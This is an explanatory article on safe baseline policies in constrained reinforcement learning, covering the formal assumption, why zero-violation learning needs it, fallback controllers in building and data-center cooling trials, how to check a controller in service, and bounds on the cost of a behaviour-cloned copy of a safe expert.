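# Safe baseline policies in safe reinforcement learning: why one is assumed, and how to build and test it

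## What a safe baseline policy is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves its decisions by trying them out and observing the results. Safe reinforcement learning studies how to do this within limits on harm when a bad trial can wreck equipment or hurt people. Some work in this field requires the learner to stay within the limits from its first day of operation, when it has almost no data on what its actions do. Algorithms that meet this requirement usually assume a safe baseline policy, which is a way of running the system that people know to be safe before learning starts. The baseline may perform badly, for example by wasting energy or driving too slowly. The learner runs it until there is enough data to try something better.

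### The constrained decision problem

For example, a controller in a plant that cools a large building might decide once an hour how hard to run the chillers. The state is the information the controller uses to make each decision: indoor temperature, weather, occupancy, and which machines are on. The action is the setting it chooses. After each action, the plant moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. The learner does not initially know these probabilities. An episode is a run of fixed length from a given starting state, in this case one day, or 24 decisions.

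A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. Two numbers measure how well a policy does, its reward and its cost. Here, the reward, which the learner tries to maximize, is the negative of the energy used. The cost measures harm. Each hour above the temperature limit adds 1/24 to it, and other hours add nothing, so a day's total cost ranges from 0, when the building never overheats, to 1, when it overheats all day.

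Real plants are similar but more detailed. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a learner that uses an array of sensor readings to choose an action every five minutes. Its reward is negative energy use, and constraints apply to both its actions and the later sensor readings. A fixed set of rules normally runs such a plant before a learner is introduced, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which reports savings of 9% and 13% over the existing rule-based controller in two live trials. Such a rule-based controller is the obvious candidate for a baseline.

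The average total cost of an episode under a policy π is its expected cost, written V_c(π). A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, combines the states, actions, transition probabilities, reward and cost with a threshold τ, the highest expected cost allowed. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

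V_c(π) ≤ τ.

For the cooling plant, let τ be 0.10, which permits an average of 2.4 hours a day above the limit. The controller in service has an expected cost of 0.04, or a little under one hour a day. The difference, 0.06, is the margin.

Safety requirements differ in which policies must respect the threshold τ. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) require it of the policy returned at the end. For the learning period, they add up the excess over the threshold across episodes, so episodes below the threshold cancel episodes above it. A policy with expected cost 0.16 in one episode and a policy with expected cost 0.04 in the next would together count as no violation. Zero violation is the stricter requirement that every policy run during learning have expected cost at or below τ, with high probability. A learner that starts with no information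 cannot meet this requirement, so a baseline is assumed.

### The assumption

The standard statement comes from Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, who present a framework named SWEET for exploring an environment safely before anyone has fixed the reward. Their Assumption 1 is that the agent knows a baseline policy π0 and a number κ, greater than 0 and less than τ, such that

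V_c(π0) ≤ τ − κ.

With the plant's numbers this reads 0.04 ≤ 0.10 − 0.06.

A learner can know that a safe policy exists without knowing the policy itself. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate assumptions. The first is the Slater condition, a property of the problem, which holds if some policy has a cost strictly below the threshold. The paper points out that this gives no protection during learning if the learner does not have such a policy. The learner must also have the policy in a form it can use in calculations. SWEET, for example, computes the cost of π0 under its current estimate of the environment, so a switch that turns the old controller back on would not be enough.

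The baseline's expected cost must also be strictly below the threshold. A learner judges policies by pessimistic estimates, which raise the estimated cost to account for uncertainty. If the baseline's expected cost were exactly 0.10, its pessimistic estimate would stay above 0.10 while any uncertainty remained, and the learner could never show that trying anything else was safe. A baseline below the threshold leaves room to try other policies. Suppose that each morning the plant's operator chose an untested policy with probability 1/16 and the baseline otherwise. Even if the untested policy overheated the building all day, the expected cost of this mixture would be 1/16 × 1 + 15/16 × 0.04 = 0.10, which is exactly the threshold.

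Lastly, the inequality has to hold in the real environment. Huang and colleagues define V_c with the true transition probabilities, which they distinguish from the learner's estimates. A controller with a cost of 0.04 in a simulator satisfies the assumption only if its cost in the actual building is also low enough. The formal statement doesn't include a way to check this.

κ need not equal the whole gap. If the plant's operator could vouch only for a cost of at most 0.05, the assumption would hold with κ = 0.05. Huang and colleagues use the phrase "safety margin" for something else, the distance from τ to the lowest expected cost that any policy could reach, and they assume that this distance is above zero as well. It can never be smaller than κ, since the baseline is itself one of the policies.

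Earlier work assumed slightly more. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the learner a strictly safe policy and its exact expected cost, c0. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) does the same and calls the baseline "inexpert", meaning that it breaks no constraint but visits too little of the environment to learn from. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) returns to the form with a margin, but it measures safety by a utility that must stay above a threshold, so its inequality is reversed.

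| Work | Baseline | Threshold | What the learner knows of the baseline's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | π0 | τ | its exact value, c0 |
| Bura and colleagues | π_b | C̄ | its exact value, C̄_b |
| Huang and colleagues | π0 | τ | that it is at most τ − κ |
| Kitamura and colleagues | π^sf | b | that its utility is at least b + ξ |
| Li and colleagues | π† | τ_j, one for each constraint | its exact value for each constraint |

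In an appendix, Liu and colleagues show that their algorithm doesn't need the exact value of c0 and keeps its guarantee with any upper bound below τ. If the operator has no such bound, the learner can estimate one by running the baseline repeatedly. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between c0 and τ. Kitamura and colleagues make the same remark about ξ. These runs are safe only if the baseline is safe, so somebody must know that it is before the learner starts estimating the bound.

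### What "safe" means in the assumption

The formal assumption is about an average over episodes that begin at the usual start. In everyday use, "safe" suggests something stronger, as do several other definitions in the field. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write a safety constraint. A limit on expected total cost is among the most popular.

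An average can hide very different patterns of harm. Suppose one controller overheats a building for a single hour on 96 days out of 100, and another overheats it all day on four days and never on the other 96. Both have an expected cost of 0.04, so both qualify as safe baselines with the same margin. An office might tolerate the first but not the second. Neither would be acceptable for a vaccine store, where one hot hour spoils the stock.

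The vaccine store needs a policy under which a harmful event never occurs in any episode, or is very unlikely to. Wachi and colleagues include both versions. A chance constraint caps the probability that the system enters an unsafe state at any point in the episode. An almost-sure constraint requires the cost to stay within its limit with probability one. Some versions apply this limit at every step, and researchers have used this stepwise form for planetary exploration and medical treatment. Stepwise limits can be needlessly strict. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which can tolerate a short burst of high energy use as long as its battery doesn't run out.

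A limit on expected cost can stand in for a limit on probability, but it is stricter than necessary. The probability of at least one hot hour in a day is never more than the expected number of hot hours. To guarantee this way that at most 5% of days contain a hot hour, the operator would have to hold the expected number to 0.05 a day, an expected cost of about 0.002. The controller in service has an expected cost about nineteen times that. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the same idea into the cost function, with a large positive cost for unsafe states and a small negative one for safe states, and proves that keeping the total at or below zero is sufficient for the probabilistic constraint. That condition is not necessary. The controller that fails on four whole days in a hundred meets the 5% limit even though its expected number of hot hours is 0.96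 a day.

Loose wording in the literature makes this easy to miss. Huang and colleagues introduce their requirement as one on the cumulative cost in each episode, which could be read as a limit on every day's cost. Their formal condition is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy chosen for each episode has expected cost at most τ. The δ allows for the risk that the learner's estimates are wrong. Neither δ nor τ limits the cost of a particular day, so the plant could overheat for three hours one day, a cost of 0.125, without violating the condition.

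The assumption also doesn't cover what happens if the baseline takes over from an unusual state. In SWEET, every episode begins in one fixed state and the learner picks a policy for the whole episode, so knowing the expected cost from that state is enough. It is not enough when the baseline can take over partway through an episode. Suppose a learner lets the building heat up all morning and hands over to the baseline at noon. The figure of 0.04 is for days when the baseline ran from midnight. If the building is already hot, the same controller might need the whole afternoon to bring the temperature back down, or might never do so on a warm day.

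*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) allows handovers of this kind. Its algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the learner takes its next action and the baseline then finishes the episode. When the sum reaches the budget, the baseline takes over. The paper therefore assumes a bound on the baseline's expected future cost in all states, as well as assuming that the baseline meets the constraint from the start. The bound is much harder to establish, because a controller may never have been in most of those states, even after years of ordinary service.

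### Baselines that are not safe baselines

Calling a policy a baseline does not mean it is safe. In conservative reinforcement learning, and in the simpler conservative bandit problems that Liu and colleagues describe, the learner must earn at least a fixed percentage of the reward the baseline would have earned. Huang and colleagues treat this as a special case of safe reinforcement learning, because a minimum reward is formally a constraint. Such a constraint may suit a company worried about lost revenue, but it would not protect the cooling plant. If the learner may use at most 10% more energy than the old controller, the easiest way to comply is to switch the chillers off.

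In other work, the baseline guides learning but need not be safe. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2020) starts from a policy that may come from demonstrations or a teacher and may itself break the constraints. Its method alternates between raising the reward, keeping the policy close to the baseline and moving it back to where the constraints hold. On five control tasks, it produced ten times fewer violations than competing methods, but did not eliminate them.

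### Falling back on the baseline

In outline, a learner with a safe baseline uses the data so far to estimate how the environment behaves, and from that computes a pessimistic estimate of any policy's cost. A policy passes if this estimate is within the threshold. On the first morning the uncertainty is so large that no policy passes, not even the baseline, so the learner runs the baseline anyway, relying on what the engineers knew beforehand. Each day of data reduces the uncertainty. Once the baseline's estimate is far enough below the threshold, the learner may run any other policy that passes. Liu and colleagues set the required gap at half the margin, so in the cooling plant the learner would keep running the old controller until that controller's pessimistic estimate fell below 0.07.

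## Why the assumption is made, and when a system in service meets it

Without a baseline or any other information about the system, the learner would have to guess its first actions. Huang and colleagues remark that it could not then guarantee zero violation, and a very small example proves this.

### Two environments that look the same on the first day

In a simplified version of the cooling plant, the learner makes one decision a day. Each morning it sends signal A or B to the chilled-water valve, which then stays put until midnight. One signal opens the valve and the other closes it, but the installer may have wired it either way round. In the first environment, A closes the valve and the building overheats all day, so A has a cost of 1 and B has a cost of 0. In the second environment, the wiring is reversed, so A has a cost of 0 and B has a cost of 1.

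A policy here is a single number p, the probability of sending A. Its expected cost is p in the first environment and 1 − p in the second. These add up to 1, so every policy has an expected cost of at least 0.5 in at least one environment, five times the threshold of 0.10. A policy is safe in the first environment if p is at most 0.10 and in the second if p is at least 0.90, but before the first day the learner has seen nothing that tells the two environments apart.

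Choosing the policy at random doesn't help. The probabilities of drawing a p of at most 0.10 and a p of at least 0.90 add up to at most 1, so one of them is at most one half. So in one of the environments, the learner breaks the constraint on the first day with probability at least one half. Under zero violation, that probability can be at most δ, say 0.05.

One day of data would be enough to tell which environment the learner is in. The violation happens only because the learner has to act before that day is over.

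The argument depends on the threshold and on which environments are possible. If τ were 0.5, tossing a coin would be safe in both environments. If the valve had ten positions and the learner knew that only one was harmful, choosing uniformly at random would have an expected cost of 0.10, which meets the threshold. But the learner would then have prior knowledge, and that knowledge is enough to certify the random policy as safe.

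The same is true of any learner that guarantees zero violation. Apart from the small probability δ, its first policy must be safe in every environment it might face, and anyone who knows the algorithm can work out that policy in advance. So the learner has a safe policy before it starts, whether or not a person supplied one. The usual assumption also requires that the policy's cost be strictly below the threshold and that someone supply the policy ready-made.

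### Substitutes for a baseline

A learner needs less prior knowledge if a weaker guarantee is acceptable. Liu and colleagues give a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, for a learner that knows only that a strictly safe policy exists and what its expected cost c0 is. The learner in the valve example knows both, since one of the two signals has zero cost.

OptPess-PrimalDual turns the constraint into a penalty. Each day it picks the policy that maximises estimated reward minus a weight times estimated cost. It then raises the weight if that policy's estimated cost was above a target, and lowers it if the cost was below. The target is the threshold minus an allowance, which starts large and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of days. The weight starts at zero, so cost has no influence on the first day's choice of policy. On later days the algorithm underestimates,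 by design, the cost of actions it has seldom tried. This makes it more likely to try them, and some turn out to be harmful.

The guarantee is that, with high probability, the total violation stays below a constant no matter how many days the learner runs. For most of the earlier algorithms the paper compares, the bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes. But safe days again cancel unsafe ones. In the valve example, a first day on the wrong signal and nine more on the right one add up to zero violation, even though the building overheated for a whole day.

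The constant can also be very large. It depends on how many days pass before the allowance falls to half the gap between c0 and τ. For a version of the cooling plant with 100 states, five actions and 24 decisions a day, the paper's formula with δ = 0.05 gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ days. This is a worst case, and a real learner would probably do far better, but the formula gives the operator no usable limit on harm. Liu and colleagues say that the algorithm violates constraints in its early episodes.

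Another substitute is a model of the system with a bound on its error. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call safety "generally ill-posed" without prior knowledge. Their learner starts with a prediction of the next state for every state and action, and a bound on the distance between the prediction and the true next state. Every environment within the bound counts as possible. They assume that at least one policy has expected cost below the threshold, by some fixed amount Δ, in all of these environments. The true environment is one of them, so this policy meets the usual assumption with a margin κ = Δ. The learner therefore has a baseline, though it has to compute it. The assumption fails in the valve example because both wirings are possible and no policy is safe under both.

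The initial model can come from recorded data or a simulator, and the bound must cover the model's mismatch with the real system. The cooling plant's operator then has to ask how wrong the model could be about any setting in any weather, including settings nobody has tried, instead of whether the old controller is safe. For a plant with years of service, the question about the old controller is usually easier to answer. A new plant has no service record, so its operator can only ask about the model's error.

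*Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (Lazic and Boutilier, 2018) reports an apparent counterexample. After a few hours of exploration, a learner with little prior knowledge regulated temperature and airflow on a large server floor safely, and more efficiently than the existing PID controllers (feedback rules that respond to the size, history and rate of change of an error). The safety claim applies to the period after exploration. Even if the exploration was uneventful, that would show only that this server floor tolerated it, whereas a guarantee has to be available before exploration begins.

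Even a simple emergency stop is a policy, and it must be safe from the state in which it begins. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) requires an expert safe controller to keep the system within its constraints from some set of starting states. The controller must also bring the system, in a limited number of steps, to a condition where the task is complete or safety can continue indefinitely. One of the paper's examples is emergency braking, which responds to position and speed and needs no explicit model of the car.

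Whether braking is safe depends on the state the car starts in. A car traveling at 20 meters per second that can slow by 8 meters per second each second needs 25 meters to stop. If an obstacle is 30 meters ahead, braking is safe, but if it is 20 meters ahead, the car hits it at about 9 meters per second. The method of He and colleagues runs the expert from many states and sorts the runs by whether the system kept to its constraints and reached the final condition, so nobody has to know the safe starting states in advance. They tested the method on simulated vehicles.

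Stopping works as a baseline for the car because a stationary car is usually out of danger. Switching off the chillers would overheat the building, so the equivalent for the cooling plant is to run every chiller at full output. If the designers sized the chillers for the hottest day of the year, this baseline is safe, and an engineer could show this largely from the design documents. It would waste a lot of energy, but the assumption allows that.

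### The engineering argument

Huang and colleagues expect the baseline to be an existing solution. They argue that many engineering applications already have one "deployed and verified to be safe", even if it earns less reward than it could. Their examples are autonomous driving, where the existing solution is a set of rules, and cellular networks, where human experts guide the settings and the system must respect requirements such as a limit on power consumption.

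*Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) makes a similar case for data centers. Rule-based cooling has kept their computers at suitable temperatures for many years, while an unreliable learned policy could overheat equipment and cut off critical services. The paper therefore treats the rules as prior knowledge for the learner.

A controller's long history is a good reason to trust it, because a company would probably have replaced or adjusted one that kept overheating the building. But that history suggests only that the controller did well enough on what the company cared about, with the equipment and staff it had then. Years without complaints are weak evidence about the controller's expected cost if nobody ever calculated it.

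In the cellular example, engineers who adjust a network by judgment may also be unable to write their policy down in the form that SWEET requires. Somebody would first have to turn their judgment into a policy, for example by imitation learning, whereas the rules in a car's software are already in a usable form.

### Old controllers alongside learners

Evidence from the field is limited. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air conditioning, cites a survey by Wang and Hong which found that only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had tested it in a real building. In the best-documented of these, the old controller stayed in place.

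Google's data centers are the best-known example. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that directly controls the cooling equipment, choosing new settings every five minutes. The on-site rules and heuristics remained as a backup, and operators could switch back to them at any time. If the AI system broke a safety constraint, the plant automatically moved to a "neutral state". Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than it might have used, giving up some savings for safety. Over nine months, the improvement over historical performance in energy used per unit of cooling rose from 12% to around 30%.

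This may not have been reinforcement learning, though the old rules play the same role either way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it, for lack of a public primary source showing that the controller used reinforcement learning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, by staff of DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, comes close to being such a source, since it describes its own core algorithm as similar to the one in the data centers.

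That paper's two live trials took place at a plant that cooled several buildings on a university campus and at another that cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each plant's old controller was a Sequence of Operations, a set of programmed rules that turns equipment on and off and sets its target temperatures and flows. These rules ran the plant by default, and the learner could act only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the learner broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or if it produced no action because of a bug or conflicting constraints. Staff on either side could also switch the learner off by hand.

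The savings of 9% and 13% come from three-month trials in which the learner and the old rules controlled each plant mainly on alternate days. The trials also compared the two controllers under the same written constraints. Both met most of the constraints most of the time, at similar rates. Some of the violations occurred because the engineers had set limits too tightly, which they later corrected with Trane. Still, the result counts against the claim that a controller in service is already verified, because nobody could have known how often the old rules broke these constraints before they were written down.

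*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, a learner for hotel cooling that has not yet controlled any equipment. The existing controllers are feedback loops that engineers tuned once at installation. Every five minutes the learner proposes a valve position for each of 104 units, but for now the system only logs these proposals while the old loops drive the valves. The design allows a unit to switch to the learner after at least five hours of logging if the predicted violation rate is below 0.40, or whenever an operator approves. The unit reverts to its old loop automatically if the measured rate reaches 0.60. These limits are loose. If a violation meant an hour above the temperature limit, a building with a violation threshold of 0.10 would far exceed it before the old loop returned. The design does prevent sudden changes by limiting each command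 to moving a valve ten percentage points. Ali and colleagues do not yet claim any comfort or energy results from a real building.

Other trials have measured results, but their published accounts give less detail about the old controller's role. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, 2025) reports 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data center, with energy savings of 14% to 21% and no violation of any safety or operating constraint. The *From PID* review describes a trial by Silvestri and colleagues in which a learner ran a real building for a two-month cooling season. The learner controlled indoor temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. The data center learner started from recorded data, using offline reinforcement learning, and the building learner started from a simplified model of the building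 calibrated on measurements.

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) had a learner adjust a heat pump's thermostat in an occupied house for a month. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, they name safe initialization as one of its difficulties. Equipment that already works may therefore not provide a policy from which a learner can start, even in a house with a thermostat, where the assumption seems easy to meet.

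Control engineers can run a trusted controller beside an untrusted one using the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) attributes to a 2001 paper by Sha. An unverified, high-performance controller runs the system until the system nears the edge of a safe region. A decision module then hands control to a simpler, verified controller. *GURU* also mentions uses in flight control and spacecraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller is a fixed maneuver in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

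Engineers disagree about how much they must prove about the backup. One approach, according to the same paper, requires extensive verification of the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, make no assumption about the backup's safety and replace proof in advance with checks while the system runs. They prove that the overall system is safe, and in a case study neural networks prevent collisions among groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers occasionally issue unsafe commands. Runtime checks can therefore also substitute for a baseline verified in advance. But checking a command requires establishing where it will lead, so the model used for the check has to contain the prior knowledge instead.

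Like the baseline in SOOPER, a Simplex backup takes over partway through, when the system is already close to danger. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that in the traditional design the backup then keeps control permanently. Designers may therefore never have to decide when to trust the other controller again, but a learner would stop improving after its first mistake. The paper's version lets control return to the neural controller and retrains it after it has caused a switch.

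*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still recommends a Simplex-style backup because full verification of realistic learning systems remains out of reach. All this solidly supports the first half of Huang and colleagues' argument, that trusted controllers exist and engineers rely on them when a learner fails. The second half, that someone has verified these controllers, needs checking for each system.

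### Checking a controller in service

A controller's record is evidence that V_c(π0) ≤ τ − κ only if the period it covers resembles the period in which the learner will rely on the controller. An engineer can compare the two periods one item at a time.

| What to check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Same cost | The logs count complaints or alarms, while the learner must limit hours above a temperature |
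| Same threshold | The old controller met a looser limit than the one now proposed |
| Same starting states | The recorded days began with a cool building, but the learner may start after a shutdown |
| Same equipment | Staff have since replaced a chiller, recalibrated a sensor or retuned the rules |
| Same operating conditions | The records cover mild months and learning begins in summer |
| Human interventions counted | Operators rescued the plant on bad days, and the logs credit the controller |
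| Enough records | There are too few days, or sensors failed during the hours that mattered |

The cost and threshold should be the easiest items to check, but checking them requires a written constraint. In the trials with Trane, the facility managers had never had to state their constraints so rigorously. The list eventually contained 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings. Suppose the cooling plant's figure of 0.04 comes from a year of temperature logs. If the logs record only alarms at 28 °C and the new limit is 26 °C, the figure is based on the wrong hours. The same problem can arise with a controller built for a different constraint, such as limiting wear on the chillers.

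When an old controller breaks a newly written limit, either the controller or the limit may be at fault. The team in the Trane trials several times found the old controller taking actions that the learner's constraints forbade, and relaxed the constraints. This is right if the limit was a mistake, but relaxing every limit the old controller breaks would make any old controller safe by definition. The engineer therefore needs a reason for the relaxed limit other than that the old controller meets it.

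The plant's 0.04 does not cover days whose starting state is a warm building, as may happen after a power cut or a holiday with the chillers off. The operator can keep the learner out of service on those days or estimate the controller's cost on them separately.

Weather matters more. Suppose the logged cost averages 0.01 from October to May and 0.10 from June to September. The yearly average is still 0.04, but a learner that starts in June has a baseline with an expected cost of 0.10 and no margin. Both Trane trials took place between the hottest and coldest parts of the year. The learner saved less energy in hot weather and under heavy load, and the paper suggests that the equipment was then close to its maximum capacity, which left little room for choice. An old controller running equipment that close to capacity also has little room to correct a mistake.

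Human help can hide an even higher cost. Suppose that on 12 summer days an operator saw the building warming and started a spare chiller by hand, preventing ten hot hours each time. Those 120 hours are about 4% of the four summer months, so without the operator the controller's summer cost would have been about 0.14, well above the threshold. The operator's help can count as part of the baseline only if someone will be on duty to give it while the learner runs and the learner's calculations include it.

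The equipment can change even when nobody replaces anything. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes how dirt, mineral scale and corrosion reduce a chiller's capacity over months or years, and how cleaning restores its efficiency at once. Records from the months after a cleaning therefore make the controller look safer than it will be later.

Sensors drift as well. At one point in the trials, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, so a chiller set to 45 °F delivered water at 43 °F. An old controller with such a sensor would make colder water than its rules specified, and its good safety record would be partly accidental. After a technician recalibrated the sensor, the water would be warmer, and the safety cost could rise without any change to the program. Drift in the other direction is worse, because a room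 sensor that reads too low makes the controller cool too little, and a log that uses the same sensor shows a comfortable building. Only a comparison with a separate, recently calibrated sensor would reveal the error.

Deliberate changes can also make records out of date. Before the trials with Trane, engineers preparing the buildings for AI control tuned the old rules to perform better, so earlier data came from a slightly different policy. An operator who retunes the old controller just before handing it to a learner should treat the result as a new candidate baseline.

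The records may have gaps. In the trials, the team found missing data, sensors stuck on one value, physically implausible readings and mismatched units. Gaps may not be random, because a fault that stops the chillers can also stop the logging. The cautious method is to count every missing hour as a hot one. If 3% of the hours from October to May are missing from the cooling plant's log, the cost for that season rises from 0.01 to at most about 0.04.

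With a calibrated sensor, unchanged rules and no interventions in those months, the operator can therefore vouch for a cost of 0.04 and a margin of 0.06 from October to May, provided the records cover enough days to rule out luck. The operator should repeat the check after any cleaning, recalibration or change to the rules, and in any case before June. The plant needs another baseline for the summer, and running every chiller at full output is an obvious candidate.

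## Copying a safe expert from recorded demonstrations

Some plants already have a safe policy, but a learner can't use it because it exists only in an operator's judgment or in a controller whose rules nobody can read. Behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of a policy from an expert's recorded states and actions, produces a copy the learner can use. This copy, or imitator, is at first only a candidate baseline, because copying errors can raise its cost above the expert's.

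### From expert to imitator

The first step is to choose the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, allow it to be any policy, so it need not be efficient. For a baseline, though, the expert has to pass the same checks as a controller in service, and its margin should be larger than the learner needs, because the copy may have a smaller one. In the cooling plant, the expert is the old controller, now a sealed unit, which has an expected cost of 0.04 from October to May.

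The plant then logs the state and the expert's action at every decision. The log must include whatever influenced the choice. If an operator checks the cloud cover before turning a chiller down, but the log doesn't record cloud cover, no policy that uses only the logged variables can reproduce that habit. Recording an expert is still often easier than writing rules. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which a person can show but would struggle to specify.

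Someone also has to label each hour with its cost, in order to check the expert's average cost and decide which episodes to copy. The fitting does not use these labels.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a common way to choose episodes, which is to rank them by total reward and keep the top k percent. A safety filter instead keeps the episodes whose total cost stayed within the threshold. If the records come from a single deterministic expert, it is better to keep every episode. Such an expert always takes the same action in a given state, whether the episode ends well or badly, so dropping the bad episodes only removes examples of difficult states. Filtering is worth considering when the records mix several experts, some of them unsafe.

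Fitting means searching a class of policies, such as all the settings of a neural network, for the one that minimises the log loss. This is the sum, over all recorded decisions, of

log(1 / π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action a in the recorded state s. A decision to which the policy gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. One to which it gives probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the fit works hardest on the decisions it gets badly wrong.

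Before fitting, the operator should set aside whole days of data for testing. Neighbouring hours are so alike that an imitator trained on 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. and tested on 3 p.m. would look better than it is. The test should use the imitator exactly as it will run, whether it samples its actions or always takes the most probable one. *Physical AI* warns that a low loss on held-out data does not guarantee success at the task. The loss is an average over all decisions, so it can be low even when the imitator goes wrong in a rare but important state.

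### How much cost copying can add

Suppose the expert is deterministic and there are only a few actions, such as five chiller settings. Let H be the number of decisions in an episode, and let ε be the rate per decision at which the imitator's action differs from the expert's in the states the expert visits.

Now imagine running both policies on the same day, with the same weather and the same occupants. As long as they choose the same settings, the building passes through the same states and the two runs cost the same. They can part only at the first disagreement. That disagreement occurs in a state the expert has also reached, so ε takes account of it. The probability of at least one disagreement in the episode is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, which is Hε. Anything may happen afterwards, but an episode's cost lies between 0 and 1, so the imitator's cost can exceed the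 expert's by at most 1. Therefore

V_c(imitator) ≤ V_c(expert) + Hε.

To preserve half the margin, the cooling plant's expected cost can rise from 0.04 to at most 0.07, so 24ε must be at most 0.03. This limits ε to 0.00125, or one disagreement in 800 decisions, about one every 33 days. An imitator that matches the expert 99% of the time does not meet this requirement, and the bound would allow it an expected cost of 0.28.

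This bound is a worst case because it treats every disagreement as if it turned a perfect day into a disastrous one, when an hour at the next chiller setting might do no harm. But it doesn't require the operator to know how the building responds to a wrong setting, which is what they are least likely to know.

The derivation depends on the chance that a day contains any disagreement, which the operator can estimate from the held-out days. If the imitator agrees with the expert at every hour of 99 held-out days, that chance is below 3% with 95% confidence, so the expected cost is at most 0.07. If one of the days contains a disagreement, the same bound requires 157 days. A season from October to May has 243 days, enough for either test, though the larger one would leave only 86 days for fitting. The calculation treats the days as independent, but two weeks of similar weather provide less evidence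 than 14 unrelated days.

The argument doesn't apply to continuous actions, such as a valve position with several decimal places, because the imitator would almost never match the expert exactly, and small errors can grow exponentially over an episode. It also fails for an expert who sometimes chooses at random, because even a perfect copy would often choose different actions from the recorded ones.

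### Removing the dependence on horizon

The bound depends strongly on the horizon, H. If the plant made a decision every five minutes instead of every hour, it would make 288 decisions a day, and the imitator could disagree with the expert only once in 9,600 decisions. Foster and colleagues show that training with the log loss avoids this penalty under certain conditions.

They compare it with the indicator loss, which counts disagreements. An imitator trained with this loss on n episodes has a disagreement rate of roughly log(|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Multiplying this rate by H gives the possible increase in cost. In the worst case, longer episodes don't lower the disagreement rate, even though each contains more decisions to learn from, because the decisions within an episode depend on one another.

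The log loss summed over an episode equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole recorded episode, apart from a term that no policy can change. Minimising it therefore fits the distribution of whole episodes. Foster and colleagues measure the remaining error by the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the imitator's distribution of episodes and the expert's. With probability at least 1 − δ, this distance is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. They prove that the chance of any disagreement between the imitator and the expert during an episode is at most four times the distance. This chance is the same whether the expert or the imitator runs the episode, so there is no extra factor for errors that lead the imitator into unfamiliar states.

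Their theorem concerns reward, but it applies to cost if the reward for an episode is 1 minus its cost. It then gives

V_c(imitator) − V_c(expert) ≤ 8 log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

in which H does not appear.

The result has four conditions. The expert must be deterministic and belong to the policy class. The total cost of an episode must have a fixed upper limit, as it does here, however many decisions the episode contains. The policy class must not grow with the horizon, which in practice means the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If the imitator learned a separate rule for each hour of the day, log |Π| would be 24 times as large and the dependence on horizon would return.

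Human experts often fail the first two conditions. Foster and colleagues find that when an expert acts partly at random, the error generally shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many days. If an operator relies on clouds that the log doesn't show, the operator's policy is outside any class of policies based on the log. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that the bound for log loss then includes the distance between the expert's policy and the best policy in the class, multiplied by a factor that grows with the horizon.

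Experiments by Foster and colleagues agree with this. They gave the imitator the same type of neural network as the expert, so its policy class was sure to contain the expert, and kept the total reward on a fixed scale while they varied episode length. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with episode length. The shortfall did grow in a task where the policy had to close a sequence of brackets in the correct order, because longer sequences required a more complex expert.

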